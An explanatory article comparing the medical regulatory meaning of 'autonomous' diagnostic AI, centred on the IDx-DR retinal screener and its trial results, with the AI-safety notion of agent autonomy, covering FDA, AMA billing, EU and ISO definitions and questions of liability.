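# Autonomous diagnostic AI in medicine and agency in AI safety: two meanings of acting without a human

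## What is being compared, and why do the two ideas get confused?

In medicine, an autonomous diagnostic device is software that issues a clinical result without a clinician first interpreting the image. In artificial intelligence research, an autonomous agent is software that takes a goal, works out steps towards it and carries them out. AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems could cause serious harm, worry about the agents because of their "agency", the degree to which a system selects actions because of their expected effect on a goal.

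IDx-DR, a program that checks for diabetic retinopathy, is an example of the medical kind. Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the retina. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that it is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans, and that fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye exams. In a primary care office that uses IDx-DR, a staff member takes two photographs of the back of each eye and sends them to a server. According to the trade magazine Retinal Physician, if the pictures are good enough, the program returns either a positive result, which tells staff to refer the patient to an eye care professional, or a negative one, which tells them to screen again in 12 months. No doctor looks at the photographs before the result comes back. The US Food and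 Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the program in April 2018, and Digital Diagnostics now markets it as LumineticsCore, the name that *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* uses.

The other kind is a software agent. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, imagine a user who asks an agent for help writing a great paper for ICML, a large machine-learning conference. An ideal agent, built around a language model, would break the request into parts by itself. It would retrieve highly cited papers from the conference, look up the subject on the internet and build an outline from what it found. The user would supply one sentence, and nobody would write down the steps or approve them one at a time.

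### Why one word covers both

According to Retinal Physician, the FDA's 2018 announcement described IDx-DR as producing its result "without the need for a clinician to also interpret the image". Mitchell and colleagues describe agents as carrying out subtasks "without direct human intervention". The two phrases are nearly interchangeable, and each defines a machine by the absence of a person. But the clinician would have looked at a photograph and named what it showed, while the person at the computer would have decided what to do next.

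Abràmoff and colleagues define autonomy as "a use case that removes the requirement for review by human experts". A use case is a way of deploying a program, so this definition doesn't specify how the program works internally. Mitchell and colleagues use "autonomous" and "agentic" almost as synonyms, for positions on a sliding scale, but they frame their subject in terms of autonomy. They avoid "agency" because philosophers commonly tie it to intentional action, meaning action explained by an agent's beliefs and desires, and nobody has shown that AI systems have such mental states. This is a sensible precaution in philosophy, but it gives "autonomy" most of the meaning people attach to agency, when medical device makers were already using the word for something else.

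The FDA decision summary, of which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* is a public copy, uses a more modest word than "autonomous", authorising the program to "automatically detect" disease. Mitchell and colleagues remark that published definitions of AI agents differ on whether they separate autonomous systems from automatic ones. When the FDA gave its permission, the maker's founder, Michael Abràmoff, spoke of "autonomous AI systems", as the trade magazine CLP reported. The label remained in use, and payers later added their own definitions. In August 2026, *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026), by Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, still applied it to a newer retinal program, AEYE-DS.

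Confusing the two ideas can lead to mistakes about both kinds of system. Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people grow as users cede control to an agent. Someone who applies that argument to a screening camera in an eye clinic may see the camera as an early case of machines escaping human control. Someone familiar only with the camera may assume that an error rate from a clinical trial is enough to evaluate an agent. Readers need to know how each system works to judge which concerns apply to both.

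### What an image classifier does

The program behind the camera is a classifier, a fixed function that maps an input, such as an image, to a score or one of a few labels. To build one, developers collect images and label each with the answer that experts gave. They run the images through a network with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, which computes a score for each image. A training procedure compares each score with the experts' answer, adjusts the weights slightly to bring the score closer to it, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. When the results are good enough, the developers freeze the weights.

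After that the program does arithmetic. It computes a score s = f(x; w), where x is the image, w the frozen weights and f the function they define. It reports "disease detected" if s is at least a threshold t, and "not detected" if s is lower. The choice of t is the classifier's operating point.

IDx-DR is a more elaborate version of this. Abràmoff and colleagues describe a set of detectors, each for one kind of lesion that marks retinopathy, such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels), haemorrhages and fatty deposits. Most are convolutional neural networks, a design suited to images, and the developers trained them on more than a million small patches cut from retinal photographs. Another trained algorithm combines the detectors' outputs into a single disease-level result. A separate image-quality algorithm checks the photographs beforehand. If they fail, it reports whether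 the problem is the field of view or the image quality, and the operator tries again.

The system was locked for the trial, with a pre-set threshold, so it could not change or learn from its patients. An outside contractor kept it, so even the manufacturer had no access. FDA's definition of a retinal diagnostic software device could be misread as describing a program that keeps learning, because it includes the phrase "incorporates an adaptive algorithm".

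Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a classifier flags at a given threshold, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it correctly clears. Suppose ten patients are screened, four with disease and six without. The four diseased patients get scores of 0.92, 0.81, 0.64 and 0.38. The six healthy ones get 0.71, 0.45, 0.33, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.05. No threshold separates the two groups, because one healthy patient scores higher than two of the diseased ones.

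| Operating point | Diseased patients flagged | Sensitivity | Healthy patients cleared | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 6 of 6 | 100% |

All three rows use the same weights and the same ten scores. Only the cut-off differs, and whoever sets it is choosing which kind of mistake to make more likely.

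In the IDx-DR trial, 198 of the 819 patients with usable results had more than mild disease. The program flagged 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and missed 25. Of the 621 patients without it, the program cleared 556, a specificity of 89.5%, and referred 65 unnecessarily. Abràmoff and colleagues treat sensitivity as the patient safety criterion because a missed patient goes home with eye disease and no referral. They consider a false alarm less harmful because an eye care provider examines everyone the program refers, so a healthy patient loses time but should not get unnecessary treatment. People weighed these harms and built the result into the product as a number before the program processed its first trial patient.

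### What an authorisation covers

A company needs legal permission to sell such a program for medical use, however accurate it is. The permission is tied to an intended use, the legally binding statement of what the device is for, which patients it is for, and who may use it. US regulations, in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, equate intended use with the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the labelling, which advertising or the product's design can also reveal. IDx-DR has a narrow intended use. Health care providers may use it, with one model of camera, to detect more than mild retinopathy in adults who have diabetes and have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. It does not screen for glaucoma, according to the accompanying warnings.

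Two US routes to market are relevant here. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* describes the route for a novel device of low enough risk that has no "predicate", meaning no comparable device already legally on the market. FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)* describes the other, which requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, including having the same intended use. IDx-DR went through De Novo in 2018 and so became a possible predicate for other devices. A later version, 2.3, went through 510(k) in June 2022, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*.

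In the European Union, the CE marking shows that a device has permission. The manufacturer puts it on the device once it has met the EU's requirements, and an independent "notified body" checks the riskier products. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a plan to simplify these rules, lists four risk classes. Class IIb, medium to high risk, is the second highest. Under the regulation's Rule 11 (text published by Lexaris), diagnostic software belongs in IIb when a decision based on its output could lead to a serious deterioration in someone's health or to surgery. If the decision could lead to death or irreversible harm, the software moves up to class III.

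European law uses the term "intended purpose" where American law uses "intended use". The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2019) defines it by what the manufacturer states in the label, the instructions, the sales material and the clinical evaluation. These are all documents, so a company could offer the same frozen weights first as an aid to a doctor who reads every image and later as a replacement for that doctor. The change would require new evidence and, in the United States, a new submission, but no retraining.

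### What an agent does

In the usual picture, an agent acts in an environment, which is whatever the agent can affect. For a software agent, this might be a computer with files, a command line and a web browser. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the text of a page or an error message, and responds with an action, such as a search, a click or a command. A goal is the outcome that makes some actions better than others. The policy is the rule that determines the next action from the observations so far. In symbols, the action at step t is a(t) = π(o(1), …, o(t)), where π is the policy and each o is an observation.

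The formula leaves out that the action changes the environment and so helps to determine the next observation. For example, an agent asked to find out why a piece of software fails its tests and repair it might run the tests and get an error that names a file. It opens the file, edits a line and runs the tests again, and a different error appears, perhaps because of the edit. Forty steps later the tests pass, through a series of steps that neither the user nor the developer specified in advance. This ability is central to how Mitchell and colleagues define AI agents, as software "capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments", meaning settings where the same action may have different results. AI safety researchers have stricter accounts of agency, some of them mathematical, but most include this loop between action and observation in some form.

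In a language-model agent, the policy is the model together with a surrounding program. The model receives the goal and observations as text and produces text that specifies an action, which the program executes. The model's weights usually stay fixed during a task, as those of IDx-DR do. Frozen weights therefore don't distinguish a classifier from an agent, although people often rely on that distinction to reassure others about medical software.

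Mitchell and colleagues grade systems by how much the model controls what the program does. The lowest level is a "simple processor", whose output has no influence on the program's next step. At a higher level the model selects tools, and above that it determines whether the program continues and which step it takes next. At the highest level the model writes and runs new code, and they argue that nobody should build systems of this kind.

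The vocabulary of agents also fits a very wide range of systems. Mitchell and colleagues count as an early precursor of artificial agents a water clock from about 250 BCE, in which a regulator kept the flow constant by responding to changes in its surroundings. One could describe the clock as having observations, actions and a goal. The same description fits the retinal camera, with the photographs as the observation, the result as the action, the clinic as the environment and finding disease as the goal. This does not settle whether the goal plays any part in how the program works, or belongs only to the people who built it and put it in the clinic.

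### The question

Suppose two clinics use the same retinal program, with the same weights and the same threshold. In one, an ophthalmologist serves as the human reader, the clinician who interprets each photograph before a result goes out. The other has no human reader, so the program's output goes straight to the patient and one fewer person can catch its errors. The manufacturer may also hear less about the program's mistakes. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, a paper on training lesion detectors with limited expert time, describes autonomous retinal readers as gaining throughput and access but losing continual feedback. It is less obvious whether removing the human reader changes the program itself, and in particular whether it brings the program any closer to selecting its outputs for their effects.

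## What does "autonomous" mean when a regulator or payer applies it to a diagnostic device?

American billing rules would treat the two clinics differently, although their software is identical. US doctors report their services to insurers and public payers using codes from Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), a list that the American Medical Association (AMA) publishes. Appendix S of that list classifies medical software as assistive, augmentative or autonomous. When the panel that maintains the codes first considered this scheme in 2021, the list had one code for an AI service. By June 2026 the panel had accepted 43, in fields ranging from cardiology to insulin dosing, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*.

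### The billing categories

The panel revised the scheme in May 2026. Under the new wording, in the American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, software is autonomous when it produces a clinically meaningful interpretation "without concurrent physician or other QHP involvement". (QHP means qualified healthcare professional, and "physician" below covers both.) Because this rules out only concurrent involvement, a physician may still order the test beforehand and act on the result afterwards. Autonomous software has three levels, which differ in how much happens before a physician can stop it.

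| Category | What the software delivers | What the physician does |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Relevant data, with no derived score or class and no conclusion | Interprets the data and writes the report |
| Augmentative | A score, index or class that differs in kind from the input, with no independent conclusion | Uses the result in diagnosis or planning, and sometimes adjusts the software along the way |
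| Autonomous, Level I | A definitive diagnosis or a recommendation for specific management | Decides whether to carry it out or reject it |
| Autonomous, Level II | A recommendation for management that is about to take effect | Has a reasonable chance to cancel it first, for example after an alert |
| Autonomous, Level III | Management that the software starts automatically | Oversees performance, usually over many interventions, and steps in to stop it |

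IDx-DR's two possible outputs, refer or screen again in 12 months, fit Level I, although the code book's 2025 edition gives retinal imaging (code 92229) as its example of an autonomous service without assigning it a level. A program that adjusted a patient's drug dose every hour until a doctor intervened would be at Level III. The American College of Physicians' *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018) reports that the physician receives IDx-DR's result. According to the warnings in FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces, physicians should review the results and advise patients about referral. The doctor therefore still decides what to do next and hands over only the reading of the photograph.

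None of the categories depends on how the software works. The appendix covers both machine learning and expert systems, which follow rules that people wrote, and it does not define "AI". It defines "automatically" narrowly, as the algorithm's work of getting from input to output. A short list of hand-written rules could count as autonomous if it delivered a diagnosis with no physician involved.

The AMA first published the taxonomy in 2022. The older wording, as the 2025 edition prints it in the American Medical Association's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* (2025), classified software by the work "the machine" did on the physician's behalf. The revision replaced "machine" with "software output(s)" and made several changes of substance:

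- **Augmentative software.** The old text required a physician to interpret the output and write a report. The new text drops that sentence and treats the output as one ingredient of some other service, such as an office visit.
- **What counts as a conclusion.** Under the old text, an autonomous conclusion could be as weak as a "likelihood of pathophysiology". The new one expects a definitive diagnosis or a specific recommendation, and it moves the phrase "likelihood of" to the assistive category.
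- **Level II.** Software at this level used to initiate options that a physician could override. It now has to leave time to cancel an action before the action begins.
- **Level III.** A physician formerly had to take the initiative to contest what the software had started. The new text adds a standing duty to oversee the software and review its performance.

With the last change, the AMA now expects more continuous attention from physicians at the highest level of autonomy than it did before, which runs against the ordinary meaning of "autonomous."

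A retinal screener must also meet the stricter test for a conclusion. FDA requires labels on such devices to warn that they provide a screening diagnosis only, which is hard to call definitive. But the new text also accepts a recommendation for specific management, such as "refer to an eye care professional."

*AMA's Appendix S* (2026), a post on the blog Discoveries in Health Policy, calls the revision's three categories "logically unstable" because they combine several axes of classification. It argues that even a decision tree with three questions fails under the present definitions. It proposes starting again with three numbered classes that have neutral names and mutually exclusive rules. The classes would be tested empirically before the AMA published them, and human control would remain a separate question.

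The appendix's wording supports much of this complaint. Assistive output may include the phrase "risk for", while augmentative output may be a "risk score", so a program that reports an 83% risk of heart failure could plausibly go in either group. Assistive and augmentative programs differ in the kind of output they produce. The autonomous category also depends on the physician's absence, and its levels depend on what happens after the output appears. Richard Frank, a member of the CPT panel, cites the 43 codes as proof that the original framework succeeded. The codes show that applicants could use it, but stronger evidence would be two reviewers independently giving the same product the same label.

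Other medical papers have begun to describe the different aspects of autonomy separately. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in clinical care, warns that a single autonomy label can hide important differences. It recommends reporting what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the work proceeds without human input, and who sets goals and remains accountable. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* has separate columns for "agentic capability", decision authority, and oversight. IDx-DR would score quite differently across those columns, because it plans nothing but issues a result that no human reader has checked.

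### FDA's wording and the device class

In 2018, FDA described IDx-DR as the first device it had authorised to issue a screening decision without requiring a clinician to also interpret "the image or results" (reported in 24x7's *FDA Approves First Self-Sufficient AI-Powered Medical Device*). This describes work that a clinician may skip, and would apply equally to a reliable chemical test strip. A trade press headline, MobiHealthNews' *FDA permits marketing of AI software that autonomously detects diabetic retinopathy*, went further by using "autonomously" where FDA's indication for use has "automatically".

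The authorisation created a new class of device, the retinal diagnostic software device, in section 886.1100 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database shows that programs from AEYE Health and other companies have since joined the class. eCFR's *Title 21* defines it as prescription software that "incorporates an adaptive algorithm to evaluate ophthalmic images for diagnostic screening". The section doesn't use the word "autonomous" or require that a clinician be absent. On the wording alone, a program could belong to the class even if an ophthalmologist checked every result.

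The regulation doesn't define "adaptive algorithm", and FDA created the class for IDx-DR, a locked program. The regulation does require a protocol for changes to the device. The IDx-DR protocol specifies how large a change must be before the company has to file a new submission with FDA and wait to sell the altered version. People at the company revise the algorithm, and FDA reviews the revisions that could affect safety or effectiveness.

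Most of the other requirements also concern people. The manufacturer has to analyse what happens when the software issues an incorrect report or an operator makes a mistake. It has to measure how much the results vary with the user and the camera, provide training in taking good photographs, and test whether that training works. It also has to warn on the label that follow-up care is critical. FDA pays close attention to the person operating the camera because there is no human reader to notice a blurred or badly aimed photograph.

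### European and international definitions

The European Union's AI Act uses "autonomy" to define what counts as an AI system. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission's *Recital 12* page officially explains that phrase as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some capability to operate without human intervention.

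The definition of an AI system requires very little autonomy. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude only systems that work solely under full manual control. A system that needs a person to supply every input still qualifies if it generates the output by itself. The guidelines list diagnostic devices trained on expert-labelled medical images as examples of AI systems. IDx-DR clearly qualifies, and so does the same program in a clinic where an ophthalmologist reads every photograph. The Commission says providers should consider the level of autonomy when they design human oversight, but the definition contains no scale for measuring it.

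The Act separates autonomy from "adaptiveness", which an AI system may or may not have. Recital 12 explains adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system change during use. A locked retinal program therefore has autonomy in the Act's sense without adaptiveness. In the American device class, the same program counts as having an "adaptive algorithm", so "adaptive" there doesn't mean what "adaptiveness" means in the Act.

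Article 3(1) also mentions "explicit or implicit objectives", but the Commission's examples are more modest than the goals that worry AI safety researchers. A developer can encode an explicit objective, for instance, by specifying a cost function, the formula that measures a model's errors, for the system to optimise. Almost every classifier is trained with an objective of this kind. The definition does not require deciding whether the finished program pursues anything.

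The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is closer to American usage, since it gives people a right not to be subject to automated decision-making. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* sorts medical AI by how much of the decision a health professional makes. Assisting systems only make suggestions, partially automated systems decide but prompt for human input in certain cases, and fully automated systems leave the least to the professional.

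ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) uses the word in a much stronger sense. It reserves "autonomous" for a system that can modify "its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight. It calls a system "automated" if it only functions without human intervention under specified conditions, and "heteronomous", the opposite of autonomous, if it operates under external control. A note in the standard refers to varying levels of automation, whereas the AI Act refers to "varying levels of autonomy".

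Under the ISO/IEC definitions, IDx-DR is automated and heteronomous, not autonomous. People set its intended use and its threshold. It cannot, on its own, start looking for glaucoma or favour short waiting lists over accurate results.

The standard defines "AI agent" more loosely, as an automated entity that "senses and responds to its environment and takes actions to achieve its goals". An agent need not be autonomous, so it may pursue a goal that someone else has set and that it can't change. One could stretch this definition to cover IDx-DR by treating the photograph as something sensed and the result as an action, but the standard gives some reason not to. It calls a system's primary output a "prediction" and notes that recommendations, decisions and actions may follow. IDx-DR produces only a prediction with a recommendation attached, and clinic staff make the referral.

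In its glossary entry *Autonomous systems*, the bidt, a Bavarian institute for research on digital transformation, objects that the ISO/IEC definition of autonomy implies that a system chooses which goal to pursue. Several other definitions say the goals are predetermined. The institute cites the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose framework for unmanned vehicles and robots has human operators, or another system, assign the goals. Autonomy in that framework is the machine's own ability to sense, analyse, plan, decide and act to achieve them. The objection is reasonable as a point about usage, since hardly anyone who buys an autonomous vehicle wants it to choose the destination. But IDx-DR doesn't meet the NIST definition either, because it does no planning.

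The table shows whether IDx-DR meets each definition as clinics use it now, and whether it would if a clinician read every image before the result went out.

| Definition | Does IDx-DR meet it? | Would a human reader change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| CPT Appendix S, "autonomous" | Yes, at Level I | Yes |
| FDA's 2018 description | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act, "autonomy" | Yes | No |
| ISO/IEC, "automated" | Yes | No |
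| ISO/IEC, "autonomy" | No | No |
| ISO/IEC, "AI agent" | Only on a loose reading | No |
| NIST, autonomy of unmanned systems | No | No |

Only the two American clinical descriptions depend on the human reader. The rest concern the system itself, and they lead to different conclusions about IDx-DR because some set a far higher standard than others.

### Levels borrowed from cars

Bitterman and colleagues (2020) proposed a scale of autonomy for medical AI, modelled on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. *When Doctors and AI Interact* lists its five levels as data presentation, clinical decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. A system's level depends on who monitors events and responds to them, whether a human decision-maker is available as a backup, and how specific the medical domain and patient population are.

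IDx-DR looks like high automation, the fourth of the five levels, because no clinician stands by to take over the reading, but the program handles only one disease in one group of patients. On the AMA's scale, it belongs at the lowest autonomous level. The scales differ because Bitterman and colleagues were concerned with whether a clinician provides backup and how broadly a system can be used, while the AMA grades how far an output goes towards treatment. The imaginary program that adjusts a drug dose every hour would reach the AMA's top level but would not count as full automation, which requires a system to work in any medical setting. Bitterman and colleagues doubted that anyone could achieve that safely in the near term, since clinicians would have to re-evaluate the system in each new domain.

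*When Doctors and AI Interact* criticises the scale, arguing that autonomy is hard to define for an algorithm that depends on so many people. IDx-DR is an example, since experts supplied the answers for its training, engineers set its threshold, and a member of staff takes every photograph. The criticism is weaker if the levels simply record which people remain on duty when the program runs. On that reading, the levels also help show who is responsible. The paper describes the underlying idea as a principle of confidence, under which the doctor's responsibility falls and the designer's or programmer's rises as automation increases.

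### Who is liable when nobody reads the image?

Suppose IDx-DR clears a patient who has serious retinopathy, and the patient loses sight before the next screening. If an ophthalmologist had misread the photograph, the patient could sue for malpractice by showing that the reading fell below professional standards and caused the injury. Without a human reader, that claim lacks its most obvious defendant. American law also allows product liability claims against companies that make defective products. Courts have more often applied malpractice and negligence rules to doctors and hospitals, and product rules to manufacturers.

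In *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, Abràmoff, Tobey and Char define autonomous AI in healthcare as systems that make clinical decisions without human oversight, "where the autonomous AI creator assumes medical liability". Abràmoff has a commercial interest in how people define the term, because he is executive chairman of the company he founded to make the retinal program (Digital Diagnostics, 2023). Accepting liability would nonetheless cost his company money when its program fails, and it would reassure primary care doctors who might otherwise fear a lawsuit over an image they never saw and couldn't interpret. Bitterman and colleagues report that the AMA also recommends holding developers liable for the errors of autonomous algorithms.

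There is a good argument for this. The company chose the training images and the threshold, and only the company can correct the program for every clinic at once. A family doctor has no practical way to catch a haemorrhage that the program missed on a retinal photograph. Making the doctor pay for the error would put the cost on someone who could have prevented it only by declining to use the program.

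The promise to assume medical liability is hard to apply. IDx-DR missed about one diseased patient in eight in its trial, and the company publishes that figure. A program that misses patients at that rate is working as its label describes, so a patient who relies on product liability may struggle to show a defect. Assumed *medical* liability should help, if it means that the company answers for a misreading as a doctor would. But a doctor is judged against what a competent colleague would have seen, and it isn't obvious whether the program should be compared with an ophthalmologist, another program or its own label.

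Other people can also cause the harm. A clinic might photograph someone who already has a diagnosis of retinopathy, which is outside the intended use, or fail to tell a patient about a positive result. The algorithm made neither error, so a company that accepts liability for its program's readings would have good reason to contest both. Stanford HAI's *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024) describes cases in which patients sued over older medical software. In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, the hospital allegedly harmed patients by failing to update the software on a surgical microscope. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a court upheld a claim that a confusing interface had led physicians to believe they had scheduled medication when they hadn't. Like the hospital in *Ambrose*, clinics that run retinal software have a duty to maintain it, regardless of who is liable for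 its readings.

Brookings's *When medical robots fail* argues that when automation replaces professional review and a preventable injury follows, the patient is due compensation, because a person in the loop might have avoided the harm. Legislatures could cap the amount to protect innovation. It also raises concerns about the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a manufacturer can meet its duty to patients by properly informing the doctor who stands between them and the product. A retinal screener has such an intermediary, since it is a prescription device and its warnings tell physicians to review results. But that doctor has no reading of the image to compare with the program's, and can do little with a warning that some negative results are wrong.

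Liability for harm from autonomous devices is unsettled. Richard Anderson, who heads the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, told Medical Economics that the law has no framework for suing a machine. He was discussing care with no human clinician present, which goes well beyond an eye test in a doctor's office. A patient harmed by IDx-DR could sue the company and the clinic, and the dispute would be over how to divide the blame between them. Neither Appendix S nor section 886.1100 divides it. A company may promise to assume liability, but authorisation to sell the device does not depend on that promise.

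Because Abràmoff's definition includes that promise, the retinal program would no longer be autonomous in his sense if Digital Diagnostics withdrew it, even if the program's weights and threshold stayed the same. The program would also lose the AMA's label if a clinic hired an ophthalmologist to read the photographs first. Regulators and payers in American medicine use "autonomous" mainly to describe how people have divided the work and the responsibility around an output. The ISO/IEC definition concerns a system's control over its own goals, and the retinal program is not autonomous under that definition.

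## How does autonomous diabetic retinopathy screening work, and how well?

At a diabetes check-up in a family doctor's office, a patient sits in front of a Topcon NW400, a retinal camera that usually works without eye drops. IDx-DR needs two colour photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision. According to the FDA summary for version 2.3, which Innolitics reproduces, the analysis requires no other information, so the patient's age, blood sugar and medical history don't affect the result.

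### From photographs to a referral

The system first checks image quality. Abràmoff and colleagues describe separate detectors for focus, colour balance, exposure and whether the picture shows the right area of retina. In their trial, operators had three attempts to pass the check. If all three failed, they used drops to widen the participant's pupils and had three more. About 65% of participants needed only one set of photographs, and 24% needed the drops.

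The lesion detectors and the combining algorithm then produce one result for the patient. Clinicians have known these lesions for more than a century and see them in patients of every race, so Abràmoff and colleagues expected detectors built around them to have a lower risk of racial bias. Their trial found no significant effect of race on accuracy, but more false alarms in people under 65, probably because younger retinas have a shiny surface membrane that the program can mistake for fatty deposits.

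The program looks for "more than mild" retinopathy. This means that at least one eye has either retinopathy of level 35 or higher on the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study (ETDRS) scale, the standard research scale of severity, or diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. The American College of Physicians gives the wording of the two possible results, and the warnings in Innolitics' copy of the original FDA summary describe what should follow each one.

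| Output | What should happen next |
|---|---|
| "more than mild diabetic retinopathy detected: refer to an eye care professional" | The practice refers the patient immediately for further examination and possible treatment |
| "negative for more than mild diabetic retinopathy; rescreen in 12 months" | The practice strongly encourages the patient to come back for another test |
| Insufficient image quality | The practice retests the patient immediately or refers them to an eye care provider |

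The system takes four photographs of at least a million pixels each and returns one of three messages, none of which specifies a lesion or a degree of severity. The current version, LumineticsCore, sends its result straight to the patient's electronic health record, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*.

### The pivotal trial

IDx, the company that made the program, paid for the trial. Between January and July 2017, the trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, at 10 primary care sites across the United States. Existing staff who had never photographed an eye operated the cameras after four hours of training.

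The trial compared the program with a much more thorough examination. After the program produced its output, a certified photographer dilated the patient's pupils and took four pairs of wide-field stereoscopic photographs of each eye. These photographs show depth and cover more than twice the area of the program's images. The photographer also took an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, which measures the thickness of the retina. Three readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the program's results.

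Of the 900 participants, 892 completed the procedures, and the reading centre could grade 852 of them. The program returned a disease result for 819 of those 852, or 96.1%, and rejected the photographs of the other 33. (One passage of the FDA summary gives 857 and 38 instead, but these don't match its own percentage.)

Under its statistical plan, the trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, and it did so comfortably. The plan also set targets of 85% and 82.5%, which the paper calls superiority endpoints, and the estimates exceeded both. But the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be a few points below the 85% target.

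FDA's main figures, 87.4% sensitivity and 89.5% specificity, are simple proportions of the patients in the trial. The paper's main figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, come from a statistical model. For sensitivity, the model's correction in this case amounts to adding half a patient to the detected group and half to the missed group, which gives 173.5 out of 199 instead of 173 out of 198.

The specificity figures differ because one is corrected for a change in recruitment. Partway through the trial, recruiters began looking for people with high blood sugar, because they needed enough patients with the disease to measure sensitivity. This "enrichment" also brought in patients without the disease whom the program was more likely to flag wrongly. The 90.7% is an estimate for patients recruited in the ordinary way. Together with the raw counts, it implies a specificity of about 87% among the enriched patients.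 The FDA summary describes the paper's sensitivity and specificity as both corrected for enrichment, but the paper corrected only specificity.

The program flagged every patient at ETDRS level 43 or above, including all 16 with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form. It also flagged 28 of the 29 patients whose photographs showed significant macular oedema. At least 24 of the 25 patients it missed must therefore have been at level 35, the lowest level that counted as disease.

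Abràmoff and colleagues compare the program favourably with ophthalmologists, whose sensitivity in three earlier studies was 33%, 34% and 73%. Those doctors examined other patients directly through an ophthalmoscope, so the comparison is suggestive at best. The program's sensitivity in the trial was ten points lower than the 97% a nearly identical version had reached on a laboratory dataset. For that dataset, experts had set the correct answers from the same flat photographs that the program received. The trial's stricter reference examination and its use of photographs taken by beginners probably account for much of the drop.

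### What the figures mean for 1,000 patients

Suppose a program screens 1,000 people with diabetes, of whom 100 have more than mild retinopathy. Based on the FDA's figures, and assuming every patient gets a usable result, it would find about 87 of the 100 and miss 13. It would also refer about 95 of the 900 others and clear 805.

A referred patient has a 48% chance of having the disease, since 87 of the 182 referrals are correct. A cleared patient has about a 1.6% chance of having it. In the trial, 73% of positive results were correct, because about 24% of the patients analysed had the disease. The general formula is

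PPV = (Se × p) / (Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p))

where PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of positive results that are correct, Se is sensitivity, Sp is specificity and p is the share of patients with the disease. At 5% prevalence, PPV falls to about 30%, with no change to the program. The patients in the trial were also sicker than an ordinary clinic's. Without the enriched participants, 97 of the remaining 500 had the disease, or 19%.

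FDA considered the 13 missed patients an acceptable risk partly because retinopathy progresses slowly and later screenings could catch it. But the program's errors aren't random; if they were, a second screening would reduce the 13 to about two. In a separate test, operators photographed 24 people ten times each, and 23 got the same result every time. If the program misses a patient this year, it will probably miss them again next year if the retina looks the same. FDA's argument therefore works only if the disease becomes easier to detect as it gets worse. The trial supports this, since the program caught everyone at the higher severity levels, but the trial photographed participants at a single visit and did not follow them over time.

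### EyeArt and AEYE-DS

Two other programs in FDA's device class do much the same job. FDA cleared one of them, Eyenuk's EyeArt, in August 2020. EyeArt reports on each eye separately and has an additional result for vision-threatening disease, according to Innolitics' *EyeArt*. The doctor's report takes less than a minute and still ends in one of two recommendations, to see an ophthalmologist or to return in a year, according to *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*.

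AEYE-DS needs only one photograph per eye and works with both a handheld camera and the Topcon desktop camera. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, several of whom work for its maker, AEYE Health, report three studies. The table shows their results with the desktop camera beside those of the other two programs. The EyeArt figures come from *Pivotal Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for Autonomous Detection* (2021), which covered 893 patients.

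| | IDx-DR | EyeArt | AEYE-DS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs per eye | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Sensitivity | 87.4% | 95.5% | 93.0% |
| Specificity | 89.5% | 85.0% | 91.4% |
| Gradable | 96.1% | 87.4% without drops, 97.4% with drops if needed | 99.1% |
| Unit counted | Patients | Eyes | Patients |

The figures in this table are not comparable enough to rank the programs. The EyeArt trial counted eyes rather than patients and took its accuracy figures from undilated photographs. The FDA based EyeArt's clearance on a narrower group of 655 participants, which excluded, among others, patients from retina specialists' practices and those with a recorded history of retinopathy. AEYE-DS correctly identified 53 of 57 patients with disease, and the confidence interval for its sensitivity, 83% to 97%, overlaps with that of IDx-DR. The total of "over 1,200 patients" given by AEYE-DS's maker appears to count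 317 people twice, because they were in the first study and were photographed again with the handheld camera. The two enrolments screened 896 people.

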